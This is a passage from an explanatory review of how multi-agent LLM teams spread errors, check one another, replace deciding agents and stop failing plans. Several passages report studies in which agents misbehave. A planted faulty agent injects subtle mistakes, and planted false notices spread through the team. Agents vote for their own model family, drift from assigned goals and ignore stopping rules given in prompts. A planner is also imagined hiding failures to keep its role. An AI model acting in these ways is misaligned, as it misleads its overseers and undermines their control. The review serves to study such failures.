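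Neither structure was consistently better with newer models. On the web research tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 48% of the time in both peer and orchestrated teams. Gemini 3 Pro did better among peers (50% against 44%), and Gemini 3 Flash did better under an orchestrator (48% against 40%). Kim and colleagues had also fitted an equation that correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the combinations they held back to test it. For each of these three models, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best, but another design did better.

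### Two measures of error

The best-known figures from this study are that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures don't measure how much more often teams fail at tasks than single agents do. Single agents failed on 53% of tasks on average, so no team could have failed even twice as often.

The ordinary way to compare failures is at the level of the task:

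task-level error ratio = (1 − team's success rate) ÷ (1 − single agent's success rate).

Kim and colleagues put this ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates give 1.18 for independent teams, 1.01 for centralised teams and 0.98 for decentralised teams, so the two designs in which agents communicate failed about as often as a single agent. The ratio varies widely between tasks. Teams failed less often than a single agent in financial analysis (0.57 with a leader and 0.60 among peers) and more often in sequential planning (1.66 and 1.55).

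The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from a different measure, which uses the tokens in the record of each run to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. Decentralised teams score 7.8 on it and hybrid teams 5.1. The independent team scores highest, which is hard to explain because its members do not coordinate at all and a separate count in the same study found no coordination failures in it. The researchers also used a single value for each design across all six benchmarks. The measure did not significantly predict success once they accounted for efficiency and other features of a team.

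Agents sometimes failed to use a fact they had already established, such as an earlier result. The rate of this error was 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents, 24.1% for independent teams, 11.2% for decentralised teams and 8.3% for centralised teams. Contradiction rates followed the same order. Agents that read one another's work therefore seem to catch some errors, and an orchestrator seems to catch slightly more than peers do. Such checking could help a team remember that a test has failed, but none of the benchmarks scored whether teams dropped plans when they should have.

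### How a false claim travels

An agent in the middle of a network can also spread errors. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled this in the way that epidemiologists model an infection. Write *s*ᵢ for the chance that agent *i* currently relies on a particular false claim. In the next round,

new *s*ᵢ = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ + (1 − *s*ᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − β*s*ⱼ)].

The product runs over every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. The spread rate β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from reading the messages of one colleague who relies on it. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim during a round. The first term covers agents that already rely on the claim and keep it, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it.

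Xie and colleagues fitted the model to teams of five agents over five rounds, with 20 runs for each layout. The spread rate was 0.67 in a star, where every message passes through a central agent, or hub, and 0.37 in a mesh, where every agent reads all the others' messages. The higher rate in the star seems to be evidence against leaders and to contradict the finding that centralised teams contain errors better.

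However, the spread rate is per link, and an agent in a mesh has more links than a worker in a star. A mesh agent that reads one affected colleague adopts the claim 37% of the time. This rises to 60% with two affected colleagues and 75% with three, which is higher than the 67% for a worker in a star who reads only the hub.

In the model, a claim grows at first across the whole network if β × ρ is greater than δ, where ρ (the spectral radius) measures how strongly the layout of links multiplies a signal. For five agents, ρ is 2 in a star and 4 in a mesh, and β × ρ is 1.34 in the star and 1.48 in the mesh. Early growth across the whole network is therefore slightly faster in the mesh. By the last round, the claim had reached 100% of the agents in the star and 98% in the mesh.

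This test for early growth fails for some layouts. In a one-way chain, where each agent passes its work to the next, ρ is zero, so the test predicts no growth, yet the claim reached 92% of the agents.

A more basic limit is that the experiment tracked a random codeword instead of a false claim. The researchers gave the codeword to one agent and checked whether it appeared in the others' output. Because a codeword has no meaning, a hub had no grounds for rejecting it, so the rates measure only how readily agents repeat what they read.

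The difference between hubs and meshes disappeared when Xie and colleagues fitted the same model to runs in which agents, in teams built with popular software frameworks, met a false claim during a real task. The rates were 0.22 (CrewAI) and 0.47 (LangGraph) for the two frameworks with a hub, and 0.27 (CAMEL) and 0.36 (AutoGen) for the two with a mesh. Teams with the same layout can evidently handle the same claim very differently. In CrewAI, which had the lowest rate, the error reached the final result in about 42% of runs, compared with at least 94% in the other frameworks, including LangGraph.

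### Where the error starts

In another test, Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. When they gave it to the hub, which leads the team, the infection rate was 100% in both LangGraph and CrewAI. When they gave it to a worker, the rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

The figures are too low to be explained only by the hub filtering out the workers' errors. Each team had four agents, so if the rate is the average share of agents affected, a worker that adopted the notice and convinced no other agent would already produce a rate of 25%. In many runs, the worker itself probably never adopted the notice. LangGraph's supervisor activates only the workers it needs, so some may have had no chance to.

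The notice was also part of an agent's standing instructions, which models learn to trust. This may help explain how far it spread. When it entered at the start of the workflow or at the hub, it reached every agent in five of the six frameworks and 89% of agents in the sixth. Several of these teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

Xie and colleagues intervened at the second, fourth or sixth step, by which time the team had produced 1.0, 2.9 or 3.9 rounds of affected work. These figures measure how much a team would have to redo, and their growth is a good reason to report a failed test early. Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections face more resistance, but the figures don't measure that, because a later intervention nearly always comes after more affected work has been produced.

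### Hubs that check and hubs that relay

The two studies' results are consistent if a hub's effect depends on whether it checks what it receives. Kim's orchestrators compared several agents' findings before combining them, but in the codeword test the hub had nothing to compare. A hub that checks each message can stop a worker's error before it reaches anyone else, but if the hub only forwards messages, the error can reach the whole team in a few steps.

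Xie and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this, because they added a check without changing who could talk to whom. Their software broke each message into individual claims and compared them with facts it had already confirmed. It blocked any claim that contradicted those facts and returned the message to its sender with the reasons.

| Team | Spread rate without check | Spread rate with strictest check | Agents affected at the end, without check | Agents affected at the end, with strictest check |
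|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub (LangGraph) | 0.42 | 0.04 | 80% | 4% |
| Mesh (AutoGen) | 0.26 | 0.05 | 76% | 8% |

The check worked in both layouts, so a team can benefit from it without a leader, but someone or something must have the authority to reject messages. When the researchers let the software detect errors but not block them, only 3.1% of runs ended without the error in the final result, compared with 2.2% for teams with no protection. With blocking, the strictest version averaged 94% of runs. A tester that can only comment on a false report may be similarly limited.

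Asking agents to review their own messages kept the error out of only 32% of final results. The strictest check used more than four times as many tokens per usable result as this self-review. It also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and a team judging its own plan seldom has one.

### One faulty member

A single agent can also introduce errors repeatedly. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested six existing team designs built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They made one agent in each team faulty without the other agents knowing, either by rewriting its instructions so that it introduced subtle mistakes or by altering its messages directly. The tasks were programming, arithmetic with hidden traps, translation and judging which of two texts was better.

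Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in teams that passed work from one agent to the next. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical teams to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of the same answer, so it can notice when one is wrong.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison favours the hierarchies. The faulty agent was always a debater or problem solver, never the judge or critic who produced the final result, so the experiment did not test a faulty leader. One of the two flat designs had only two members, so half the team was faulty. There were also only two designs of each kind, and one flat and one linear design were used only for programming, where a faulty agent does the most harm.

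Teams without a hierarchy can get some of the same protection. Huang and colleagues let each agent challenge the messages it received and added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. In the two most vulnerable teams, one flat and one linear, these measures together recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance.

Code that ran but did the wrong thing lowered performance more than code with syntax errors. Performance also fell more when more of an agent's messages contained errors than when each message contained more errors. In a failing project, the most harmful agent may be one that regularly submits unfinished work that looks complete.

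### How much a hub should trust itself

A hub that checks other agents' work must decide how far to trust its own judgement. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) varied this level of trust in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*. Groups of seven agents judged whether 448 claims from the fact-checking website Snopes were true or false. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence score, and a formula combined its verdict with those of the agents it was connected to. In the star arrangement, six agents reported to a hub, whose combined verdict became the group's decision.

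The hub multiplies its own confidence by a self-weight α and each colleague's confidence by 1 − α. If everyone is equally confident, an α of 0.5 gives all seven agents' votes equal weight. At 0.75, the hub's vote counts three times as much as anyone else's, so at least five of the six others must disagree with the hub to overrule it.

With GPT-4o in every role, the hub was right 69% of the time when only the others' votes counted, about the same as one GPT-4o agent alone (70%). This suggests that the six copies mostly made the same errors. Accuracy was 77% with equal votes, 82% when the hub's vote counted three times, and 77% when only the hub's verdict counted, though it had still read the others' reports. The hub was therefore most accurate in this experiment when the others could overrule it, but only by a large majority.

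Fully connected groups of equals did about as well as the star, with 85% accuracy at the same self-weight. The 3-point difference may be chance, since Han and colleagues report standard errors of up to 9 percentage points. Connecting each agent to all the others rather than to two neighbours raised accuracy from 79% to 85% and shortened the time to agreement from 5.1 rounds to 3.4. However, dense groups whose agents gave little weight to their own views were more likely to settle on a wrong answer with high confidence. Software computed every update, so these results reflect a voting rule more than the agents' own tendency to conform.

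Han and colleagues also tested whether strong workers can make up for a weak hub. They divided a centralised team into two branches, one using the hub's model and the other a different one. The team was right 82% of the time when GPT-4o was the hub, and 77% when GPT-3.5 was the hub and GPT-4o was in the other branch.

Kim and colleagues found the opposite on web research. Teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did slightly better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers: 42% against 37% for Claude models, 23% against 18% for Gemini models, and 21% against 19% for GPT models. The hub's job probably explains the difference. In Han's teams, the hub judged each claim itself, and the workers could offer little beyond their opinions. In Kim's teams, the workers searched the web, and the orchestrator could only combine the evidence they found. A leader deciding whether to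 stop a project needs both good judgement and workers who can find out what is going wrong.

In Han's experiment, the hub also agreed more often with workers that used the same model. A GPT-3.5 hub agreed with GPT-3.5 workers 81% of the time and with GPT-4o workers 69% of the time, although the GPT-4o workers were more accurate. Han and colleagues suggest that hubs favour reasoning that resembles their own. But agents that use the same model may also make the same errors, which could produce this pattern even if none of them had read the others' reports.

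### Why benchmarks disagree about flat and layered teams

Direct comparisons of flat and hierarchical teams on shorter tasks have produced conflicting results. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) favours flat teams. Its flat teams of three, five or seven agents discussed a question for two to four rounds and then took a majority vote. In its hierarchical teams, a leader gave each agent its own instructions, read the answers and made the final decision, which could overrule the majority. Larger hierarchical teams also had two managers between the leader and the other agents.

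The questions tested common sense, multi-step reasoning, social understanding and the detection of implied hate speech. Flat teams scored 5.26 points higher on average, but the size of this advantage is uncertain because the reported per-model scores imply an average of 8.2 points and the per-task differences imply 3.7. The advantage was statistically significant only for the common-sense and multi-step questions.

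Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) favour hierarchical teams in *OrgAgent*. Their hierarchical team is organised like a company, in which three executives plan the work and decide which agents to use, a drafter and usually a reviewer produce the answer, and a final layer checks its form. In the flat version, seven agents with the same job titles work together as peers.

| Task and model | Flat | Layered |
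|---|---|---|
| Linking facts across texts (MuSiQue), GPT-5 mini | 50.3 | 69.0 |
| Linking facts across texts, GPT-OSS-120B | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| Linking facts across texts, Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6 | 32.6 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0), GPT-5 mini | 28.8 | 63.4 |
| Reading comprehension, GPT-OSS-120B | 31.1 | 63.1 |
| Reading comprehension, Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2 | 44.8 |
| Reasoning about long stories (MuSR), GPT-5 mini | 62.5 | 64.8 |
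| Reasoning about long stories, GPT-OSS-120B | 69.0 | 59.5 |
| Reasoning about long stories, Llama 3.1 8B | 37.4 | 34.0 |

Model size does not explain the disagreement. Muralidharan and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but layers helped a model of that size, Llama 3.1 8B, on two of the three tasks in *OrgAgent*.

The kind of question is a better explanation. In the two reading tasks, a reviewer can check an answer against the text. Common-sense questions have no such text, and stories require more interpretation, so a leader or reviewer has less evidence for judging an answer and a vote may be safer. This would match the pattern in longer tasks, where a central agent helps if it can check something.

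Scoring may also account for some of the difference. The reading tasks are scored by how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, so a correct answer can lose points for being long. The layered team decided in stages what its final answer should look like, which may have kept the answer short. It also used 46% to 79% fewer tokens, partly because its executives could leave out agents they did not need. The two versions therefore differ in workflow, in who sees what and in how many agents take part, as well as in authority, so the experiment is better evidence for this layered design than for leaders in general.

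### Bad news on its way up

Each layer that can stop an error can also lose a fact. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimated how many findings reach the top of a tree of agents in which each agent summarises what it receives. With *N* findings and *k* levels of summary, the expected number that survive is

*C*ᵏ × *N*^(1 − δ).

Here *C* is the chance that a single finding survives a single summary, and δ measures how much harder it is for a finding to survive when there are many others. (This δ is unrelated to the recovery rate in the spread model.) He estimated *C* at 0.57 and δ at 0.34 from records of research agents in use.

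If one agent reads 100 findings directly, it carries forward about 12. If ten agents each summarise ten findings and a leader summarises their reports, about 7 survive. About one instruction in sixteen also leads an agent to do something other than what was asked, so delegation lowers the figure to about 6. But the leader reads only ten reports instead of 100 findings, so it has far fewer chances to absorb an error. He concludes that extra levels are worthwhile for keeping errors out, not for preserving information, and that two or three levels are usually enough.

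At these rates, a failed test, as one finding among many, would reach the final summary 12% of the time with one level and 6% with two. The true figures are probably higher, because the study by He measured how often agents mentioned or used search results, many of which they were right to ignore, and because a good tester would mark the failure as urgent. Even so, the loss is another reason to send failed tests straight to the leader and everything else in summaries.

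He also examined 743,819 tool calls from agents in use to see when they delegate work. They delegated mostly at the start of a session, and each doubling of the material in an agent's context made delegation slightly less likely. If they had delegated to cope with accumulating information, they would have done so more often as the session went on. The way these agents divided their work therefore depended little on how the work was going. A team whose plan starts to fail halfway through may still have the structure it chose when the plan looked sound.

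## Rotating roles and replacing the agent that decides

A team stuck on a failing plan can also change which agent decides. "Rotation" can mean any of four changes, which the planner, coder and tester can illustrate.

| What changes | Example | Does someone who did not choose the plan now decide whether to continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking order | The tester reports before the planner instead of after it | No |
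| Task roles | The coder runs the tests and the tester writes the code | No |
| The right to decide | The planner approves the first stage and the tester approves the next | Yes |
| The agent itself | A new agent without the team's history takes over the planner's decisions | Yes |

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compares synchronous debate, in which all the models give their verdicts at once, with round-robin debate, in which they speak in turn. Later speakers in a round-robin have already read someone else's verdict, so the order can affect who influences whom, but it doesn't change any agent's rights.

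*Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reassigns roles for each question. Every agent tries every role, the agents score one another's attempts, and each role goes to the agent with the highest average score for it. A better tester may find problems sooner, but if the planner still makes the decisions, the agent that chose to start the plan also chooses whether to continue it.

Adding an agent does not necessarily divide authority. *AuthorityLens* (2026) measures how many participants must act together before a system can do something, and notes that a spawned agent often becomes another holder of the same authority. If the planner creates a copy that can also approve spending, either can continue the plan without the other's consent. Adding an agent changes who controls the plan only if the planner loses the right to decide or the new agent can block the planner's decisions.

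### The arithmetic of successive reviewers

Suppose three agents each review a failing plan, and any one of them can stop it. If each reviewer wrongly continues with probability 0.6 and their errors are independent, the plan survives all three reviews with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. If their errors always coincide, the plan survives with probability 0.6, the same as with one reviewer.

Extra reviews also increase the chance of stopping a sound plan. If each reviewer wrongly stops a sound plan with probability 0.2, three independent reviews will stop nearly half of sound plans (1 − 0.8³ = 0.488).

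Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common failing plans are. In the earlier example of 100 plans, half are failing (worth −2 each if continued) and half are sound (worth +2 each). The table leaves out the resources used during and between reviews.

| Independent reviews | Failing plans continued | Sound plans continued | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| One | 30 | 40 | 20 |
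| Two | 18 | 32 | 28 |
| Three | 10.8 | 25.6 | 29.6 |
| Four | 6.5 | 20.5 | 28 |

The third review adds little, and the fourth does more harm than good. If only 20 of the 100 plans are failing, even one review is too many, because the total falls from 120 with no review to 104 with one and 73 with three. If the reviewers share all their errors, the second and third reviews change nothing. A team should therefore know how often its plans fail, and how often its reviewers make the same errors, before it gives each reviewer the power to stop a plan.

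### New executives and old loans

Banks offer some of the best evidence on replacing human decision makers, because they have to record when they give up on a loan. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. Turnover among senior executives predicted both how much a bank set aside for loan losses and how much bad debt it wrote off. Loan losses did not predict turnover, which counts against the idea that executives were fired because of bad loans.

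This was not an experiment, so other explanations are possible. A board that has decided to clean up its loans might both replace the executives and order the write-offs. New executives may also want to write off loans quickly, while the losses can still be blamed on their predecessors. Some of those loans might have recovered, in which case writing them off was like stopping a sound plan.

Dunegan, Barton and Duchon's *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, a study in a working organisation, found conditional support for having different people make the first decision and the later ones.

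The main evidence against replacing the agent that decides comes from *Vicarious Entrapment*, by Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky. In four experiments on investments, hiring and auctions, people put more into someone else's failing decision when they felt connected to that person. Either taking the person's perspective or sharing attributes with them was enough to produce the effect. It appeared even when continuing cost participants their own money, and among economics students who had learned to ignore sunk costs.

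An agent that takes over from a copy of itself has nearly everything in common with its predecessor, and a prompt such as "continue your colleague's work" encourages it to take that colleague's perspective. No one has tested whether either produces anything like the effect seen in people. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, o4-mini gave a division slightly more money when it had inherited the failing investment than when it had made that investment itself, so changing the decision maker did not help there.

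The threat of replacement can discourage a decision maker from reporting failure. *Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002), a study of commercial lending, found that closer monitoring and changes of decision maker both reduced escalation. But some lenders resisted downgrading risky borrowers because a downgrade would bring intervention, and they increased their commitment to those borrowers. An agent team could have the same problem if the planner loses its role whenever it reports a failure. Having the software trigger the handover directly from test results would be safer.

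### Elected and rotating leaders

No controlled experiment appears to have tested whether passing the right to decide from one LLM agent to another changes how long a team stays with a failing plan. The closest work is on elections, or on protocols that replace a leader when it fails.

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents harvested a shared resource for up to six cycles. The remaining resource grew back up to a limit, but the simulation ended if the agents took nearly everything. In groups with elections, four agents with different personalities proposed policies at the start of each cycle, and the others voted for one. The winner's policy guided the harvest, though agents could still take as much as they liked. Other groups kept one leader throughout or had none.

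The table gives the results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents with instructions to be honest.

| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected each cycle | 179 | 4.5 |
| Fixed, average of four personalities | 167 | 3.8 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 |

Across all models and settings, elections raised the total harvest by 55% compared with no leader and by 17% compared with fixed leaders. However, the average for fixed leaders includes competitive ones, who try to outdo everyone else. A fixed prosocial leader, who cares about the group's harvest, did better than elected leaders did on average. Elections therefore seem to protect a group from being stuck with a bad leader, but a group that already has a good one may gain nothing from them.

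The comparison is somewhat unfair to elections, because losing candidates still harvested. In groups with one candidate of each personality, the competitive candidate took about 11.5 units per cycle, nearly twice the sustainable share of about 6. However, much of the benefit of elections probably came from choosing a good first leader rather than from replacing leaders later, because groups under a fixed competitive leader usually collapsed in the first cycle, before a second election could have helped.

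An earlier experiment, *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (2024), also favoured elections. Teams of three GPT-4 agents worked more efficiently when they elected leaders than when they followed a predetermined one. The difference (*t* = 1.84 with 38 degrees of freedom) is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that elections could not reduce efficiency.

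Agents can also vote for reasons unrelated to the plan. In transcripts from *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), some agents in a leadership election appealed for votes from agents of the same model family. Such votes could keep a planner in its role while its plan was failing.

Some systems replace a leader whenever its proposal fails. *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) borrows such a protocol from blockchain networks, which have to work even if some members are malicious. The leader proposes an answer, and each follower votes against it if the follower's own answer is better. According to *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025), a proposal needs two thirds of the votes, and votes from agents with better reputations count for more. If it falls short, another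 agent becomes leader and makes its own proposal.

Voting on a leader's plan lets a team reject it, but only if enough followers have a better one. If they share the leader's mistake, the bad proposal passes. Jo adds that a mediocre proposal can win a majority even when other agents have better answers, because the team votes on only one proposal at a time, and that a run of bad leaders causes long delays. If 60% of proposals were rejected, for example, a team would need 2.5 rounds on average to accept one. Jo's alternative has no leader. Several agents answer in parallel, and other agents score every answer.

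### What a new decider inherits

In some protocols, a new leader starts by collecting its predecessors' work. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) describes a protocol that replaces a leader that becomes unreachable and requires the new one to gather the team's latest answers first. This preserves progress if answers improve with each round, as the protocol assumes, but it also preserves a bad plan if the team has been refining one.

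A shared log can have the same effect without any such rule. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit for a fictional hedge fund, while news and messages pressed them to favour companies with low emissions. On their own, all the models except GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal for 30 steps. The researchers then had the other models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted toward low emissions.

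Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profit.

In a longer version, the agent had instructions to reduce emissions first and switch to profit later. GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase and ten steps of the second before another model took over. Most successors invested new money in profitable companies but failed to sell the low-emission shares they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently moved all the money within ten steps. These experiments measure adherence to a goal and involve no losing investment, but the behaviour resembles funding a new project without closing the old one.

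GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the goal until the prompt specified that the whole budget, including shares the agent already held, had to serve it. With that instruction, it followed the goal consistently, but most of the other models changed little. A handover prompt could similarly specify that existing commitments are open to review.

Telling a new agent that the work is not its own is unlikely to help, since Xiao and Yu detected no difference when they relabelled notes in this way. The form of the handover may matter more. In another of their experiments, agents searched for an answer, and the first page of results listed one document supporting the right answer and another supporting a wrong one. Listing the wrong one first made nine of the ten models choose the wrong answer more often, by 8 to 66 points. When the models received all the evidence in full without having to search, the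 order had a detectable effect on only one of them. The two set-ups differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a new decider should receive the full test results, not just a list of leads with the old plan at the top.

Giving a new agent a summary is riskier than giving it the raw results, because the agent it replaces usually writes the summary. If the old agent described a failed test as "a minor issue to fix", the new one may never learn that the test ruled out the whole approach.

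A new agent can also inherit unfinished work. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tested three coding agents on tasks they had already solved from a clean start. When the agents had to start from the state left by earlier work, they failed 62% to 81% of the time. Some of these failures would also have happened on a second clean attempt, since agents do not solve the same task every time. Even so, the two agents strongest from a clean start failed most often with inherited work, so a more capable successor may not be enough.

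Clearing the log, the summary and the files does not change the model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* of "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. *Why Retrying Fails* shows how strongly failures can overlap even across fresh attempts by one agent. The coding agent USEagent solved 33.2% of its tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, but would have solved 86.7% within five if its failures had been independent. For OpenHands, the figures were 26.8%, 44.1% and 79.0%.

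These gaps arise largely because some tasks are hard on every attempt. They are about the size expected if all five attempts shared the same outcome 70% of the time and were independent otherwise. If three reviewers were that similar, and each had a 60% chance of continuing a failing plan, the plan would survive all three reviews 48% of the time, compared with 22% if the reviewers were independent. This is only a rough guide, because writing code is different from reviewing a plan, but it suggests that fresh copies of one model are far from independent. A reviewer that is built on another model and really disagrees, like the authentic dissenters in human groups, has a better chance of stopping the plan.

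The same overlap weakens the earlier estimate of how much old failures harm a new attempt. *Why Retrying Fails* calculated the 11.3% success rate after a failure from a single figure, how often one agent succeeded within three attempts. Hard tasks could explain that figure even if the old failures in the context did no harm.

### Restarting with a cleared context

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to watch a coding agent work on real software problems and stop it when failure looked likely. A new agent, built on the same model as the first, then tried again without its predecessor's history. In one version, called a cold restart, it started from scratch. In the other, it could look at its predecessor's code changes, which were described as unverified and were not applied unless it chose to use them.

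| What happened after the monitor raised an alarm | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing, the first agent continued | 66.6% |
| Cold restart | 66.8% |
| Restart with the old changes available | 71.8% |

The monitor was set to stop up to a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. About 67 of every 100 runs would have succeeded, so it stopped about 17 of these by mistake. Restarting could help only if the new agents more than made up for those losses, and with a cold restart they barely did.

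Wang and colleagues did not pass on a written summary because they had noticed that long summaries led new agents back into the old reasoning. Code changes carry less of that reasoning, and an agent can test them. Making the changes optional is a useful model for replacing a planner, because the new planner can keep good work without accepting the old plan.

Each restarted agent also had a new budget. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) cites earlier work in which continuing a run did better than a cold restart with the same total number of tokens. A new agent has to spend some of its budget relearning what the old one knew. The same work found that early signs of failure were weak predictors of which attempts at a given problem would succeed.

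A fresh start also does not help if the agent cannot solve the problem. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), clearing the context changed how runs failed but did not raise their success rate. Each condition had only 20 attempts, and the results differed by one success. In another experiment, an agent started from a clean workspace and received all the earlier failed solutions, marked as failed. It came close on four tasks, passing 99 of 100 relevant tests on one, but completed none.

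When to restart may matter more than whether to restart. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimated an agent's chance of success at each step of a failed run. The decisive mistake was usually adopting a wrong diagnosis, often while the agent was only reading code. In one case, a search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and its estimated chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to zero. LLM judges tended to blame a later step, such as the failed test. A new deciding agent that rejects only the last failed step could therefore keep the diagnosis that caused the failure.

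*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends restarting when new corrections no longer change what the agent does, for example when it keeps editing files it chose under an obsolete plan. The new agent should start from the current specification. Otherwise it has to infer what the team wants from a mixture of old requests, rejected proposals and corrections, and may repeat the original misunderstanding.

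A new decider without the history may also give up too easily on a plan that other people or agents rely on. Tewari accounts for this reliance by subtracting a penalty for each action that a revision changes. Suppose a repaired plan is worth 7 and changes two actions, while a new plan is worth 9 and changes eight. The new plan is worth 2 more but changes six more actions, so it is better only if the penalty per change is less than 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33. At a penalty of 0.5, the repaired plan is worth 6 and the new one 5. In Tewari's model, if making a new plan carries no penalty of its own, others' reliance on the old plan is the only reason to keep it. A new decider should therefore receive a list of who depends on the current plan, even if it receives nothing else.

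### Stopping rules fixed in advance

Without replacing any agent, a team can also separate the choice to start a plan from the choice to continue it by setting the conditions for stopping before it spends anything. At that point, the team has no failing investment to defend.

The simplest rule is a limit on time or attempts. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) limited coding agents to three attempts at an operation that had failed because of a technical fault. The limit did not significantly change how many tasks they completed. Operations recovered from temporary faults, but retrying did not help when the connection was lost for good. The rule covered only repeated tool calls and left the agent to decide what to do next, so it was unlikely to change a bad plan.

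Restarting every plan after a fixed number of steps can lower the success rate. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarting every run at step 10 would have lowered the expected success rate by 7 percentage points, because some of those runs would have succeeded without a restart.

Stopping rules that take account of the work do better than time limits. Wang and colleagues compared their monitor with a time limit, setting both to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. The monitor saved 20.4% of the tokens, and the time limit saved 11.4%. With their method, the team must still decide in advance how many good runs it is willing to lose.

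The team that needs 4 more units to finish a plan worth 10 could sensibly stop if the chance of success falls below 40%. But the threshold has to change with the number of units still needed. Once only 2 remain, the team should continue at any chance above 20%, and a fixed 40% threshold would end some plans worth finishing. The team should therefore agree on the formula in advance, dividing the units still needed by the plan's value, and update the figures as it works.

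Someone other than the planner should supply those figures, because a planner that estimates its own chance of success can keep the plan going by being optimistic. The software should also enforce the result, since the agents Zhang and colleagues studied often ignored a stopping rule that appeared only in their prompts.
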